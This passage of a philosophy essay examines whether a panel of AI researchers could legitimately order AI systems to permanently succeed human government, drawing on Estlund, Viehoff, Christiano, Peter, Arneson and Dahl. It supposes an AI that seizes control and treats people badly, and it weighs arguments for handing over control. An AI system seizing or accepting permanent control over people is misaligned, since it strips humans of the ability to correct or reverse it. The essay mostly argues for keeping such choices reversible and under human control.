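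Estlund's solution is that people are qualified only if they accept the correct account of who is qualified, so no qualified person can disagree with it. Copp objected that this is ad hoc and asked why his own outlook should be disqualified merely because he rejects the principle. Estlund replies with the example of Mary, whose views are otherwise decent but who thinks that nobody who is mistaken about anything deserves an acceptable justification. It seems right to disqualify her because of her view about who deserves a justification. Estlund argues that people must be right about matters at the core of political justification, such as racial equality, and that who is owed a justification is one of them.

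Mary gives Estlund's argument less support than it needs because her view is extreme, whereas Copp accepts that people are owed justifications and disputes only the exact terms. Lister adds that if people must accept the true standard to count as qualified, then all qualified people accept it by definition, whatever it is. The requirement then passes its own test only because it could not fail, which makes it partly dogmatic, as Estlund wanted to avoid.

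Lister considers a narrower version that avoids the problem, in which only doctrines that support using political power would have to be acceptable to everyone qualified. The requirement itself normally counts against using power, so it would no longer need to pass its own test. He finds this version unattractive because it lets governments have sectarian reasons for refusing to act, as when Socrates suggests not enforcing contracts in order to make people less materialistic. But the narrower version would be enough to protect the engineer, who only needs a reason why the panel may not imprison her.

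### Whether any procedure for choosing succession could pass

Brennan defends voter exams as the lesser of two injustices. He allows that they may violate the requirement, because he treats acceptability as one consideration among others, to be weighed against competence. Lister reads Estlund as putting legitimacy first, so that nobody may exercise power if no justification meets the requirement. He contrasts this with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that people may sometimes have to choose between illegitimate government and no government, which implies some higher standard for choosing.

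Brennan's argument requires a higher standard of that sort. Even with such a standard, the argument would give the panel little help, because a society has to choose an electorate but does not normally have to order that AI succeed humanity.

A referendum on handing control to AI systems would avoid ranking citizens. If a majority voted in favor, opponents could not complain that other people had more votes. The tax example showed that a law can be legitimate despite qualified objections to its content, but the handover would also create a new and permanent relation of rule between AI systems and people. Estlund doesn't discuss this case, though his reasoning about unequal votes suggests that the new relation would need its own justification, because an unequal arrangement is still unequal when people adopt it by equal votes. One natural justification would be that the systems are fitter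 to govern.

A referendum on succession would also lack some of the usual support for majority rule. Estlund claims that democracy tends to decide well, and a tendency appears over many decisions. A permanent handover is a single choice, so a qualified person could accept majority rule on taxes but doubt that it would do better than chance on succession.

Under Estlund's requirement, succession could be illegitimate even if every adult on Earth agreed to it. Copp points out that the requirement conflicts with the plausible idea that unanimous actual consent is enough for legitimacy. Estlund accepts the conflict and answers with what he calls the "space to change" argument. People's views change over time, and he sees no reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification she accepted in college. If a policy will last, her accepting it today isn't enough, because she might reasonably come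 to reject it.

That argument seems to apply especially well to permanent succession, which would bind everyone to the opinions they held on one day and bind people not yet born to opinions they never held. Estlund requires only that a lasting policy have some justification beyond possible qualified objection. A few irreversible policies may have one, so the argument can't rule them all out. People also make decisions that later generations can't undo when they dam valleys or cut down ancient forests. But a dam leaves later citizens able to decide almost everything else, so it is much easier to justify to people whose views may change. An arrangement that let humans take back control would also be easier to justify, but if they could really do so, it would no longer be a handover.

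Agreement for different reasons wouldn't satisfy Estlund either. A Buddhist might welcome succession as release from attachment, and a utilitarian because it would increase total happiness. Lister distinguishes convergence theories, which would accept such agreement, from theories like Estlund's, which require shared premises. Under a convergence theory, succession would be legitimate if every qualified outlook contained some reason to accept it. That standard is only slightly easier to meet, because a single qualified outlook without such a reason would still block succession.

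If no justification is acceptable to all qualified points of view, Estlund's default is that the authority or legitimate power doesn't exist. Neither the panel nor a government acting on its advice may then imprison anyone for obstructing succession. The implications are less clear for a company that builds a successor without giving orders to anyone. Stopping the company would take coercion, which also needs a justification. An employee who thinks AI systems would be wonderful successors need not be crazy or vicious, and he could object to a ban as sincerely as the engineer objects to the panel. If his objection defeated the ban, the requirement would protect the people bringing succession about.

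Lister shows that this conclusion is too quick, because a test that demands unanimity has to specify what counts as not exercising power, and qualified people can disagree about that. A law against domestic violence restricts violent husbands, but it also frees other people to defend their victims without committing a crime, so it isn't clear that a state with the law exercises more power than a state without it. Nor is it clear that a state exercises less power by leaving the company alone, since its police and courts protect the company's data centres from anyone who tries to shut them down. If the company's systems will end up governing everyone, that protection hardly keeps power out of people's lives.

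A ban is also easier to make acceptable than succession. The employee objects to the content of the ban, but a law can be acceptable despite such objections if the procedure behind it is acceptable. If majority rule is acceptable at all, voters can pass a ban without claiming that anyone is fitter to rule than anyone else, and without creating a permanent ruler. The employee keeps his vote and can try to persuade others to repeal the ban.

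## Other reasons to deny experts the right to rule

Someone who finds Estlund's acceptability requirement too strict, or too poorly supported, can still deny that the panel may rule. Viehoff suspects that people accept such requirements mainly because they think no other objection to rule by experts works, and he argues that one does. His own objection assumes nothing about who is qualified, and it doesn't even assume that people are equals. The philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from equality, but he doesn't think citizens must argue only from reasons they share.

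### Knowing whom to obey

Viehoff begins with the best case he can make for obeying experts, which adapts Raz's idea of authority as a service. People ought to do what morality requires, but they often misjudge what that is. If someone else judges a matter more reliably than I do, her authority can make up for my unreliability, because I can do better by following her directions than by trusting my own opinion.

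Expertise can sometimes give someone authority. In one of Viehoff's examples, a passenger on a plane has a heart attack. A doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself, but he can tell another passenger what to do. She has a duty to help save the man's life, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to do it, so she ought to do what he says because he says it. But his orders bind her only because she already has reason to save the man, and the doctor needs no special insight into whether she does. Governments claim broader authority. They tell people what to do all things considered, and enforce it. A ruler whose authority came from expertise would therefore have to be an expert on how to weigh competing aims, which is a moral question.

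Obedience also makes up for my unreliability only if I can tell whom to obey. Suppose that the engineer at the power grid would be right 60% of the time if she judged questions like succession for herself. Two eminent panels always give opposite answers to these yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time, so the other is right 10%. If the engineer picks the better panel 60% of the time, and her choice has nothing to do with which questions the panels get wrong, obeying makes her right 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), slightly less often than judging for herself. Obeying helps her only if she picks the better panel more than 62.5% of the time.

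Under what Viehoff calls the identifiability condition, the subject must be better at identifying the expert than at answering the question herself, by enough to make up for the expert's own mistakes. If she could identify the expert reliably but doesn't bother, the expert still has authority over her.

Political authority requires most people to have reason to obey the same expert, which Viehoff calls the convergence condition. For many skills, this condition is easy to meet. I can't make shoes, but I can tell whether a pair fits. Two people with different ideas about medicine can both see that one doctor's patients recover more often. Viehoff argues that moral expertise is harder to recognise because I have to judge someone's past moral decisions with the same ability I would use to make such decisions myself. If you and I still disagree about morality after careful thought, we will probably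 identify different people as moral experts. Each of us might then have good reason to follow the person we identified, but neither expert would have authority over the whole community.

People might instead look at how experts reach their judgements. We can fairly easily tell when someone is unbiased, but too many people are unbiased for this to single out a ruler. Unusual moral insight might, but the rest of us would need our own moral views to recognise it.

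People might benefit from obeying an expert without knowing that she is one, as young children benefit from their parents' better judgement while obeying them simply as parents. A society might obey everyone with a certain title, and do well as long as the title went to wise people. Viehoff doubts that this would last. A title that brings power also brings money and admiration, so people will try to get it without becoming wise. Subjects who don't know why they are supposed to obey can't tell when the reason no longer applies, and the people in power have little incentive to tell them.

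A citizen can compare the panel's forecasts with what happened, even if she couldn't have made them herself, so she may have good reason to believe what the panel predicts about AI systems. But she can't check in the same way whether it is right about how much human self-government matters compared with comfort or safety. She can only ask whether its judgements match her own considered view. If she cares a great deal about self-government and her neighbour cares only about total happiness, they will trust different moral judges. The panel could limit itself to conditional orders, such as how to transfer control safely if people want to transfer it. Like a doctor's instructions, these would bind only people who already had reason to pursue that aim.

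Viehoff may understate how far people can agree on who has a good moral track record. Most people now agree that the early opponents of slavery were right, and a society could look for people who are good at anticipating such changes of opinion. Its members would still rely on their own moral views, but they would share those views. However, a good record on past questions might be little guide to someone's judgment about succession, which is unlike anything people have had to decide before. Viehoff accepts that his argument depends on broadly empirical assumptions about moral disagreement in modern societies.

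The argument also covers only half of the panel's claim. It denies that the engineer has a duty to obey, but Viehoff does not address whether expertise could help make coercion legitimate. Objecting to jailing her requires some account of how people should treat one another.

### Public equality

In Christiano's view, the state exists to establish justice, which requires advancing everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what this involves, and their own interests and limited experience bias their judgement. Even a fair law can look like favouritism to someone who would have weighed those interests differently. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) therefore argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. He calls this the principle of public equality. It requires an equal say in collective decisions,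 liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and expression, and an economic minimum. Even people who lose a vote can see that they had an equal say.

The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that an autocrat who brought about just results would also satisfy the principle. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, replies that people who know how biased human judgement is would conclude that the autocrat was neglecting the interests of everyone who had no say. He gives the same kind of reply to the suggestion that competent people should get extra votes. People disagree about what makes someone competent, so any official standard would be partisan, and those with fewer votes would have good reason to think that the state gave their interests less weight.

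A retired nurse who learns of the panel's order may agree that its members are the leading AI researchers, but not that they are the right people to weigh her interests against everyone else's, or against whatever AI systems might achieve. Even if they have been fair to her, she can't see that they have.

In *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), an excerpt from his book, Brennan criticises an earlier version of Christiano's argument. He takes Christiano to believe that it is wrong to express the view that one person's political judgement is better than another's. Brennan gives the example of his brother-in-law, a surgeon. He would be rude to walk around a shop telling everyone that he knows more about medicine than they do, but if a customer started choking, he should say so and take charge. A bystander who felt insulted and wanted to flip a coin for the job would behave badly. Brennan thinks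 that voters who take offence at epistocracy resemble this bystander.

The example shows that ranking people's judgement isn't always disrespectful. But nobody in the shop suspects the surgeon of serving his own interests at the customer's expense, and this kind of suspicion is central to Christiano's case. Brennan answers that voters mostly vote for what they take to be the national interest. He expects the same of an epistocratic electorate as long as it has at least a few thousand members, but the panel has only 200.

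Brennan also objects to Christiano's slogan that justice must be seen to be done. He argues that people can see justice being done only if it is being done, so if epistocracy produces more just laws, democracy only makes people think they are seeing justice. This objection works against the slogan but less well against the principle behind it, because an equal vote is visible whether or not the resulting law is just. Brennan could still reply that a large enough gain in justice would outweigh visible equality.

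Public equality also limits what majorities may do. Christiano thinks that if a legislature voted democratically to stop one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two, its decision would have no authority. By the same reasoning, a referendum that handed government to AI systems permanently would seem to have no authority, because it would take away everyone's vote. Christiano counts democratic rights as necessary for public equality, so on his view supporters of the handover can't defend it as equal treatment by pointing out that everyone loses the same thing.

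### Equality when one person knows best

Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), accepts that Christiano gives good reasons to have democratic institutions, but argues that Christiano doesn't explain why anyone must obey them. I can respect your capacity for judgement by protecting your freedom of speech or giving you a vote, but that doesn't mean I should act on your judgement when it is mistaken. Appealing to personal autonomy doesn't help either, since I gain a tiny share of control over millions of other people and lose a large share of control over myself.

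Viehoff's own account starts from friendship and marriage. He describes a couple who want to lead a Christian life together. One is a church deacon who knows much more than her spouse about what this requires. They would do better in some respects if she made all the important decisions, but they would no longer be living as equals, so they have reason to share the decisions even if they sometimes choose worse. This case is unusually favourable to the expert, because the couple share an aim and agree about who understands it better.

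Viehoff thinks fellow citizens should also live as equals. One reason is that laws regulate private life, so anyone with more power over the laws has more power over their friends, neighbours and spouse.

He then explains how equality can create a duty to obey. Citizens need common rules, for example about property and taxes, but they disagree about which rules are best. If they are committed to equality, they can't let the richest or strongest decide. But they can settle the matter if they all accept as binding the result of a procedure that gives them an equal say. Suppose I could give myself a tax exemption that would slightly improve the whole system, and nobody could stop me. I should still pay, because exempting myself would mean using a power over our common rules that other people lack. The procedure has authority over me even if I am a better judge of tax policy than the voters.

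On this account, the researchers' superior judgement doesn't release them from a democratic ban on succession. The account also applies to an AI company that gives no orders. If the company can bring about succession only because it has computers and money that others lack, it would be using unequal power to decide everyone's future, even if it chose well.

But Viehoff doesn't treat equality as an absolute barrier. In his view, a democratic procedure can lose its authority if it is too unlikely to reach good decisions, or if citizens vote only for their own benefit. He also says there may be limits to friendship with a "moral sage", because sometimes the better outcome matters too much to give up. The panel's defender could say that succession is such a case. Viehoff doesn't specify how much equality is worth, so his account can't rule this out. Still, if a majority's decision were bad enough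 to lose its authority, the panel would not automatically gain any.

Viehoff's account is also based on equality between citizens, not self-rule. He allows that flipping coins or accepting an impartial outside arbitrator's decisions could preserve equality too, though there are other reasons to prefer democracy. The researchers can't be outside arbitrators, because they are citizens with a stake in the result. An AI system that ruled all humans alike might leave them equal to one another, so the account gives a stronger objection to the researchers making the decision than to the handover itself.

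### When expertise runs out

Peter gives expertise a larger role. She argues that it can ground authority if an order also activates a reason that people already have. In an example she takes from Enoch, drivers always have a reason to stop if someone starts to cross the road, but they don't have to stop until someone does. Similarly, drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, and when an authority tells them all to keep left, their reason to coordinate becomes a reason to keep left. The financial expert's directions about retirement don't activate a reason in this way, so they remain advice.

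Peter thinks being right by luck isn't enough to give someone legitimate authority. A flight attendant who panics and shouts random instructions lacks it, even if the instructions happen to get everybody off the plane quickly. To have it, the attendant must know what to do or be ready to defer to someone who does.

The panel's order might give people a reason to obey if succession were best and required millions of people to act together. But telling drivers to keep left works because they expect one another to follow the rule. If most people intend to ignore the panel's 200 researchers, who hold no office, the order won't help people act together and so won't give them that reason to obey.

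Peter's other doubt, mentioned earlier, is that people can often validly contest claims to political expertise. Her examples are abortion, climate change and social services, which all involve facts and values that are hard to establish. When expertise can't settle a question, she thinks people's accountability to one another can take its place. Two people who can't tell which of them is right can agree on a compromise or appoint an arbitrator, and then hold each other to the result. Succession involves uncertain predictions about new technology and disagreement about the value of human self-government, so it seems at least as contestable as her examples.

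In her 2023 book *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter ranks these sources of legitimacy. According to Hollebrandse (2025), a master's thesis on the book, she holds that the will of the citizens grounds legitimacy only when nobody has an advantage in knowing what should be done. When we do know what is right, leaders must do it, according to the University of Warwick's *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy, Fabienne Peter*. On this view, a democracy could lose legitimacy by ignoring what its experts know. Other philosophers still think legitimacy comes from citizens' wills, and *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens* defends that position against Peter's charge of arbitrariness.

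### What experts could still do

All of these views leave room for experts within a democracy. Viehoff does not object to choosing able people for offices that already have authority, such as seats on a commission that licensed powerful AI systems. Only the people who choose these officials, not everyone who must obey them, have to judge their reliability well. He is more cautious about permanent rules of selection, since the skills that seem important now may be the wrong ones in 50 years.

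Christiano would let citizens decide what society should aim for and how to trade one aim against another, while experts work out how to achieve those aims. He used to think it was enough that the experts were in fact pursuing the citizens' aims. A critic, Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need some reason to be confident that the experts are doing this. Citizens don't have to understand the science, because rival experts and political parties have an incentive to raise the alarm when something is seriously wrong. Under this arrangement, the public could decide that AI must never take lasting control, and researchers could warn which systems would make such control hard to prevent.

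An expert council with the power to block a handover is a harder case. Christiano allows courts to strike down laws that clearly violate public equality, if they do so reliably and leave other laws alone. A council limited to protecting everyone's democratic rights might qualify on the same grounds. On Viehoff's egalitarian account, the council's extra power would be a drawback to weigh against the harm it prevented. Peter's answer would depend on how well the experts understood the danger.

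Peter's view is also the most likely to permit the panel's order. She would require robust knowledge that succession was right and an order that activated people's existing reasons to act.

### If everyone could recognise the panel's expertise

Suppose someone proved that the panel had better judgement than other people about values as well as forecasts, and anyone could check the proof. Viehoff's argument about whom to obey would then fail, because people could identify the expert and would agree on who it was. Peter would lose her main reason for doubting that expertise can settle the question, and a panel that everyone recognised might well be able to coordinate them.

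Christiano could no longer say that the standard of competence was partisan. He would still hold that people have an interest in being recognised as equals, but much of his case for equal votes depends on disagreement and bias. If everyone could see that the panel weighed their interests fairly, it would be less clear why its power should make them feel inferior.

A proof that only specialists could follow would do much less to support the panel's claim to decide. The engineer would still have trouble telling real experts from impressive rivals, and the nurse still couldn't see that the panel had treated her fairly. Peter's view gives people less protection here, because that protection depends on whether they have valid grounds for contesting the experts' claims, not merely on whether they contest them.

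Viehoff's argument from equality would still hold even if there were a proof that everyone could follow, since the deacon's spouse already knows that she is the better judge. The argument would be easier to outweigh, though, because there would be less doubt about how much people stood to gain by obeying. It would also be less relevant if the proof persuaded everyone to support succession, because it concerns how equals should settle disputes and there would be no dispute to settle.

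The panel's order would matter most to people who recognised its expertise and still refused to obey. Their refusal could be rational. Viehoff himself sets aside choices, such as romantic ones, in which acting on your own judgement can matter more than choosing correctly. A person may reasonably reject a spouse picked by an infallible matchmaker. If humanity's choice about governing itself is partly of this kind, people could have reason to make it themselves even if they knew the panel would choose better.

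## Emergency, consent and delegation as sources of expert authority

Even people who deny that knowledge confers authority usually accept that some experts have authority. A flight attendant may take charge after a crash, a central bank sets interest rates, and a court can strike down a law. These experts' authority rests on something besides their knowledge, such as an emergency, consent or delegation, and the panel's defenders could try to show that the panel has a similar basis for its authority.

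### The flight attendant

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, describes a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says, and he refuses. According to traditional consent theory, nobody has authority over a person who hasn't agreed to it, so her instructions don't bind him. Joe may still have other duties, such as a duty to help the injured, but under this theory he has escaped any duty to obey her just by behaving badly.

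Estlund finds this hard to believe. He points out that consent theorists already treat some consent as void, such as consent given under threat, and he asks why a refusal should always count. Under his alternative, normative consent, a refusal of someone's authority is void if it would be wrong to refuse, and the person who refused is in the same position as if she had agreed. Joe is therefore under the attendant's authority even if he refuses it.

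The case involves real authority because Joe has a duty to obey even some of her mistaken orders. Suppose she orders him to fetch bandages, and he correctly thinks that finding fresh water should come first. Estlund thinks Joe should still get the bandages, "unless the stakes were especially high".

Most people have never had a chance to accept or refuse their government's authority, and nobody asked the engineer at the power grid whether she accepted the panel's. Estlund thinks not being asked doesn't matter if refusing wouldn't have changed a person's duties.

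Some wrongful refusals still count, as in Estlund's example of the car. He contrasts it with a roommate who never lets you play the stereo, and thinks that at some point the roommate's refusals stop mattering and you may turn it on. He isn't sure what separates the two cases, but he notes that taking the car interferes with someone's property, while treating a refusal of authority as void doesn't permit anyone to interfere with a person or her property. So even if normative consent gave the engineer a duty to obey the panel, its members would need a separate justification for imprisoning her.

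### Whether the consent does any work

Many readers will suspect that the injured passengers explain Joe's duty and that the imaginary consent adds nothing. Estlund's *Normative Consent and Authority*, a later handbook chapter, answers that facts can guarantee a result without explaining it. If someone has won a gold medal in gymnastics, she must be strong, but the medal isn't what makes her strong. Similarly, the facts about the crash may guarantee that the attendant has authority, but she has it because those facts make it wrong to refuse consent. This reply meets the objection, but it doesn't show that the theory's explanation is right.

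Frank raises a more damaging objection in *Against Normative Consent* (2016). I already have a duty not to kill you for pleasure, so requiring my consent to that duty would be pointless. Requiring consent makes sense only when a duty leaves me some choice about how to fulfil it. If I have promised to lend each neighbour one of my garden tools every month, I must agree to lend something, but I can choose the hedge trimmer or the rake. Frank thinks political authority faces the same dilemma. Either people already have a duty to obey, whose source still has to be explained, or they have a vaguer duty that they can fulfil in other ways. Joe might fulfil his by looking after the injured without accepting anyone's command.

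*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* goes further and argues that Joe need not be despicable. He may be admirable if he helps the other passengers and follows the attendant's lead whenever he is unsure. The dissertation adds that any duty to obey her would cover only orders that help with the rescue.

Estlund can answer part of this. A rescue may go badly if every passenger reconsiders every order, so passengers have good reason to accept the flight attendant's direction in general and not only when she is right. But the point about scope seems correct, and Estlund also says that authority has limits. The attendant's authority to tell Joe to carry bandages doesn't extend to telling him how to vote.

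Estlund extends the theory to governments by appealing to a "compliance gap", the shortfall in obedience compared with a society whose members believe that the law binds them. He cites an official estimate that tax evasion cost the United States $353 billion in 2001. He argues that if closing the gap is important enough, it would be wrong to refuse to promise obedience, so people are bound as if they had promised. Edmundson (2011) doubts that a theory like this keeps enough of the virtues of real consent to show that citizens must obey. Even if it does, the theory applies only where obedience serves a purpose nobody could rightly refuse to support. Courts and taxes plausibly serve such a purpose, but the engineer and the panel disagree about whether succession does.

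### "Someone worse will build it first"

The panel's members might say they are in the attendant's position. Suppose they believe a reckless company is a year away from building an AI system that will seize control and treat people badly. They say the only way to prevent this is to give control to a better system first, and that this will work only if people like the engineer do as they are told.

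Appealing to the threat of a worse actor is a better argument than praising the successor, because it presents succession as a rescue rather than as a valuable project. Estlund says that even if my religion is the true one and a temple to my god might be enormously valuable, you would have no duty to obey me if I ordered you to help build it. You might have a duty to obey me if I were organising the rescue of a drowning swimmer.

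The appeal to emergency still depends on what succession is worth, which people dispute. After a car crash, by contrast, everyone wants the injured to live. Suppose that continued human control is worth 100 on some scale, succession on the panel's terms is worth 60, and succession by the worse actor is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the worse actor succeeds when the panel holds back, then holding back is worth 100 × (1 − p) on average, and going ahead is better only if p is more than 40%. Someone who values the panel's version at 10 should favor holding back unless p is more than 90%. So two people could agree about how dangerous the worse actor is and still disagree about whether there is an emergency that justifies succession.

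Estlund's remark about high stakes also raises a serious problem for the panel. Joe's duty to obey a mistaken order ends when the stakes are especially high, and few decisions have higher stakes than succession. So the engineer need not obey the panel if it is wrong about succession, and a panel she must obey only when it is right has no authority over her on this question.

Emergencies also end. The attendant stops giving orders when the rescuers arrive, and nobody thinks she should direct the passengers for the rest of their lives. If the danger is a reckless company, the panel could ask for help in shutting it down, or for temporary control over the computers it needs. The panel's defenders may reply that another reckless company will come along, and that only a system with permanent control can keep stopping them. That could be true, but then they are asking people to accept a new form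 of government, and the fact that an emergency prompted the proposal isn't enough to justify it.

There may also be two panels, each convinced that the other is the worse actor and each citing an emergency that its own work helped to create. This doesn't automatically disqualify them, since an attendant who helped cause the crash could still organise the rescue. But the injured passengers would need help even if she stopped giving orders, whereas this emergency might disappear if both panels stopped building AI.

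The panel's case would be much stronger if almost everyone agreed that the reckless company existed, that its success would be a catastrophe, and that only immediate cooperation would prevent it. The engineer might then have a duty to follow the panel's instructions for a while, but she would have no duty to help make the arrangement permanent.

### Authority from better results

A simpler way to connect knowledge with rule is to say that whoever would rule best may rule. In *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy*, Richard Arneson argues that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. He agrees, with some qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he doesn't think democracy has any further value that would make it legitimate if another system would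 produce better results.

Arneson doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy, because he states and defends the premise that connects good results with the right to rule. The premise is also hard to reject altogether. In his 2019 draft, Estlund finds it implausible that democracy is required no matter how disastrously it performs, even if an alternative would be much better for everyone. He admits that his own acceptability requirement faces the same challenge, since one can ask why justifying power to people who are often mistaken matters so much if it means giving up much better and more just decisions. He doesn't say how much better the alternative would have to be.

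Of the theories considered so far, Arneson's is the most favorable to the panel. But his test compares forms of government by how they work over time, and the panel proposes to give one order and then hand over power. The panel's record is little evidence of how government by AI would work over the following century. The panel also has to do better than every feasible alternative, including a democracy that listens carefully to the panel's advice and one that waits ten years before deciding.

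If a government is legitimate only because it produces good results, it stops being legitimate when some alternative would do better, and its subjects then have reason to replace it. They couldn't do so after a permanent succession. Someone who cares only about results should count this against succession, because replacing a government is the usual remedy for bad results. The objection would be weak if there were extremely good evidence that AI systems would go on governing well, so Arneson's view can't rule out succession in principle. But on that view, the panel's right to act depends on evidence that a forecasting record doesn't provide.

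### Power on loan

Democracies give experts a good deal of power even when there is no emergency. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Voters don't elect the people who set the rates, but Parliament gave the Bank the job and could take it away.

Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, treats unelected bodies that answer to elected ones as borderline cases. Some people call them democratic because their legitimacy comes indirectly from voters. Under a wider definition of epistocracy, central banks and the European Commission are epistocratic institutions inside a more or less democratic system. It matters more that someone accountable to voters can still change the arrangement than what we call it.

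Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, argue that elected government itself can put competent people in charge. Representatives have a lot of freedom between elections, so they rule over other citizens. In a well-designed system, holding office would give them incentives and experience that ordinary citizens lack, and repeated elections would tend to select people who are good at the job. Landa and Pevnick are describing what representative democracy could achieve, and they accept that many actual representatives have no special competence.

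Landa and Pevnick also explain why it isn't enough for rulers to take turns. If a country gave everybody an IQ test every four years and let only the top tenth vote, different people would rule at different times, but the rest could still reasonably object to the test. Landa and Pevnick think elections can select for competence without running into this objection. If they are right, AI researchers who want more influence over succession can stand for office or persuade those who hold it. To justify bypassing elected government, the panel would need to show that the government was failing badly, and even that wouldn't show that these 200 people should replace it.

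Vandamme compares democracy with Brennan's council of people who pass an exam. He chose it because he considers it one of democracy's most plausible rivals, since the public could decide what the exam covers and anyone could take it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that such a council might be better at finding the means to a given end. But he thinks good decisions must also be impartial, meaning they don't give some people's fundamental interests more weight than others' for arbitrary reasons. Experts are morally imperfect like everyone else, and Vandamme argues that including everyone equally and making rulers answer to everyone reduces the risk that rulers will favour people like themselves.

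He concedes that this argument may not show what would be wrong with taking the vote from one person or a very few. But the panel excludes nearly everyone. Its members might know exactly how to transfer control safely and still give too little weight to people whose lives are unlike their own, and those people could not remove the panel's members.

A legislature could give AI researchers real authority over matters such as safety tests by appointing them to a public commission, with fixed terms and a duty to explain their decisions. It is much less clear that a legislature could authorise the commission to order that AI permanently succeed humanity.

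### Dahl on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed a similar problem during the Cold War in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He examines what he calls guardianship, rule by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue. Nuclear weapons seem ideally suited to guardianship because few political questions are as complicated and none has larger consequences.

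Dahl thinks decisions about nuclear weapons show why guardianship fails. Someone has to decide whether to destroy an enemy's cities after the enemy has destroyed yours, and whether surrender would ever be better than war. These are moral questions, and he sees no reason to think weapons specialists are especially good at answering them. Their training may even dull their moral sensitivity.

He gives an example of a choice with no expert answer. One strategy offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost everyone in the United States. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population. An expert might estimate the probabilities, though often very roughly, but can't tell people which gamble to take. Choosing between a small risk of extinction under AI government and a larger risk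 of lesser disasters under human government is the same kind of problem.

Dahl also distinguishes delegating authority from alienating it, or giving it away. When citizens delegate authority to officials, they can take it back. Guardians would hold theirs permanently, and citizens could remove them only by revolution. Succession could be even harder to reverse. People have overthrown human rulers many times, but they might have no chance against AI systems that controlled the economy and the police.

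People can also give authority away without meaning to. In a passage of the book that appears in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, Dahl argues that if most people know too little to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate, they have lost control, even if democracy looks the same from the outside. He thought this had already happened with nuclear weapons, and wrote that "it is very far from clear how, if at all, we could recapture" control over them. More recently, van Buuren argued in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that some ideas about nuclear strategy make weapons policy more compatible with democracy than others do, but that none makes it compatible enough.

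Democracies already let a few people make decisions that could end civilisation, and the panel's defenders could cite this as a precedent for succession. But Dahl was describing a failure of democracy, not recommending it. Nuclear weapons also leave some room for correction as long as nobody uses them, because voters can replace the president and governments can dismantle the weapons. Permanent succession is closer to using the weapons, since people could not reverse it afterwards.

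His distinction gives the legislature a practical test. It could let a commission put AI systems in charge of the power grid for ten years if people could really take back control afterwards. A legal right to take it back would be of very little use if no engineer still knew how to run the grid by then.

### Whether voters could authorise succession

The panel could avoid many of these objections by asking the public to vote. Estlund begins his 2019 paper with an old puzzle about this: "Is democracy required even if voters would decide against democracy?" He sets that case aside to ask to what extent better results could justify departing from democracy, so he doesn't settle whether people may vote to stop governing themselves.

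Estlund's earlier discussion of consent suggests one answer. He notes that most major consent theorists have thought some rights are inalienable. On their view, a person can't become a slave by agreeing to it, even if she understands the agreement and sincerely wants it. If she can't enslave herself, it is hard to see how a majority could put everyone under permanent rule, including those who voted against it and those not yet born.

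A slave contract is wrong because of the cruelty involved, but also because the slave can't leave if she changes her mind. Permanent succession would share the second problem even if the AI government were benevolent and life under it were otherwise nothing like slavery. Estlund's point that people need space to change their views applies here too.

But it seems undemocratic to deny a large majority what it voted for, and whoever enforces the prohibition might look like one of Dahl's guardians. Democracies have also given up self-government before. In 1933 the legislature of Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion close to bankruptcy, voted to suspend its own powers, and an unelected commission governed until 1949. Newfoundlanders were fortunate that Britain was willing to give them a say again in a 1948 referendum, in which they narrowly chose to join Canada. After a handover, humans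 would depend in the same way on AI systems being willing to consult them.

Under a ban on permanent succession, voters could still let AI systems make most decisions for ten years and renew the arrangement as often as they liked. They would lose only the benefits that depend on nobody being able to reconsider. An advocate of succession may think these benefits are important, because a future demagogue could otherwise end a good AI government. But that is an argument for protecting people from their own later choices, and the voters of one year have a weak claim to do that to everyone who comes after them. A vote could plausibly authorise the ten-year arrangement, which falls short of handover as long as people can really end it, but it is much more doubtful that a vote could authorise permanent succession.

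### Blocking and authorising

A legislature could instead give the panel only the power to veto lasting transfers of control to AI systems, which would resemble Brennan's epistocratic veto. If the panel wrongly blocked a transfer, people could still vote to change its powers or abolish it, but they couldn't do so after a transfer it had wrongly authorised. The public can therefore delegate a power to block and later take it back, whereas a power to authorise permanent succession would let the panel give away authority that belongs to the public.

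Blocking can also do harm. If AI government would prevent diseases that human government doesn't, people will die while the panel hesitates. A panel that could block forever without appeal would also be a kind of guardian. So the legislature should keep the power to replace the panel's members, even though this makes the veto less secure.

It could also require both the panel's approval and a majority vote. With the earlier figures, if the two groups' errors are independent, both would wrongly approve a bad succession 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4), compared with 10% if the panel decided alone. But both would approve a good succession only 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), compared with 90% for the panel alone.

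Supporters could bring back a rejected proposal whether it was good or bad. If a bad proposal came up ten times and the errors were independent, it would have about a one in three chance of passing at least once. In practice, the errors would probably not be independent, so the chance could be lower. Still, supporters of permanent succession have to win only once, which is a reason to limit how often anyone can raise the question.

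In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Either scientists or the public could keep the ban in place by withholding their agreement, but neither could lift it alone. This division of labour is sensible, because scientists would judge whether the technology is safe and everyone would judge whether they want it.

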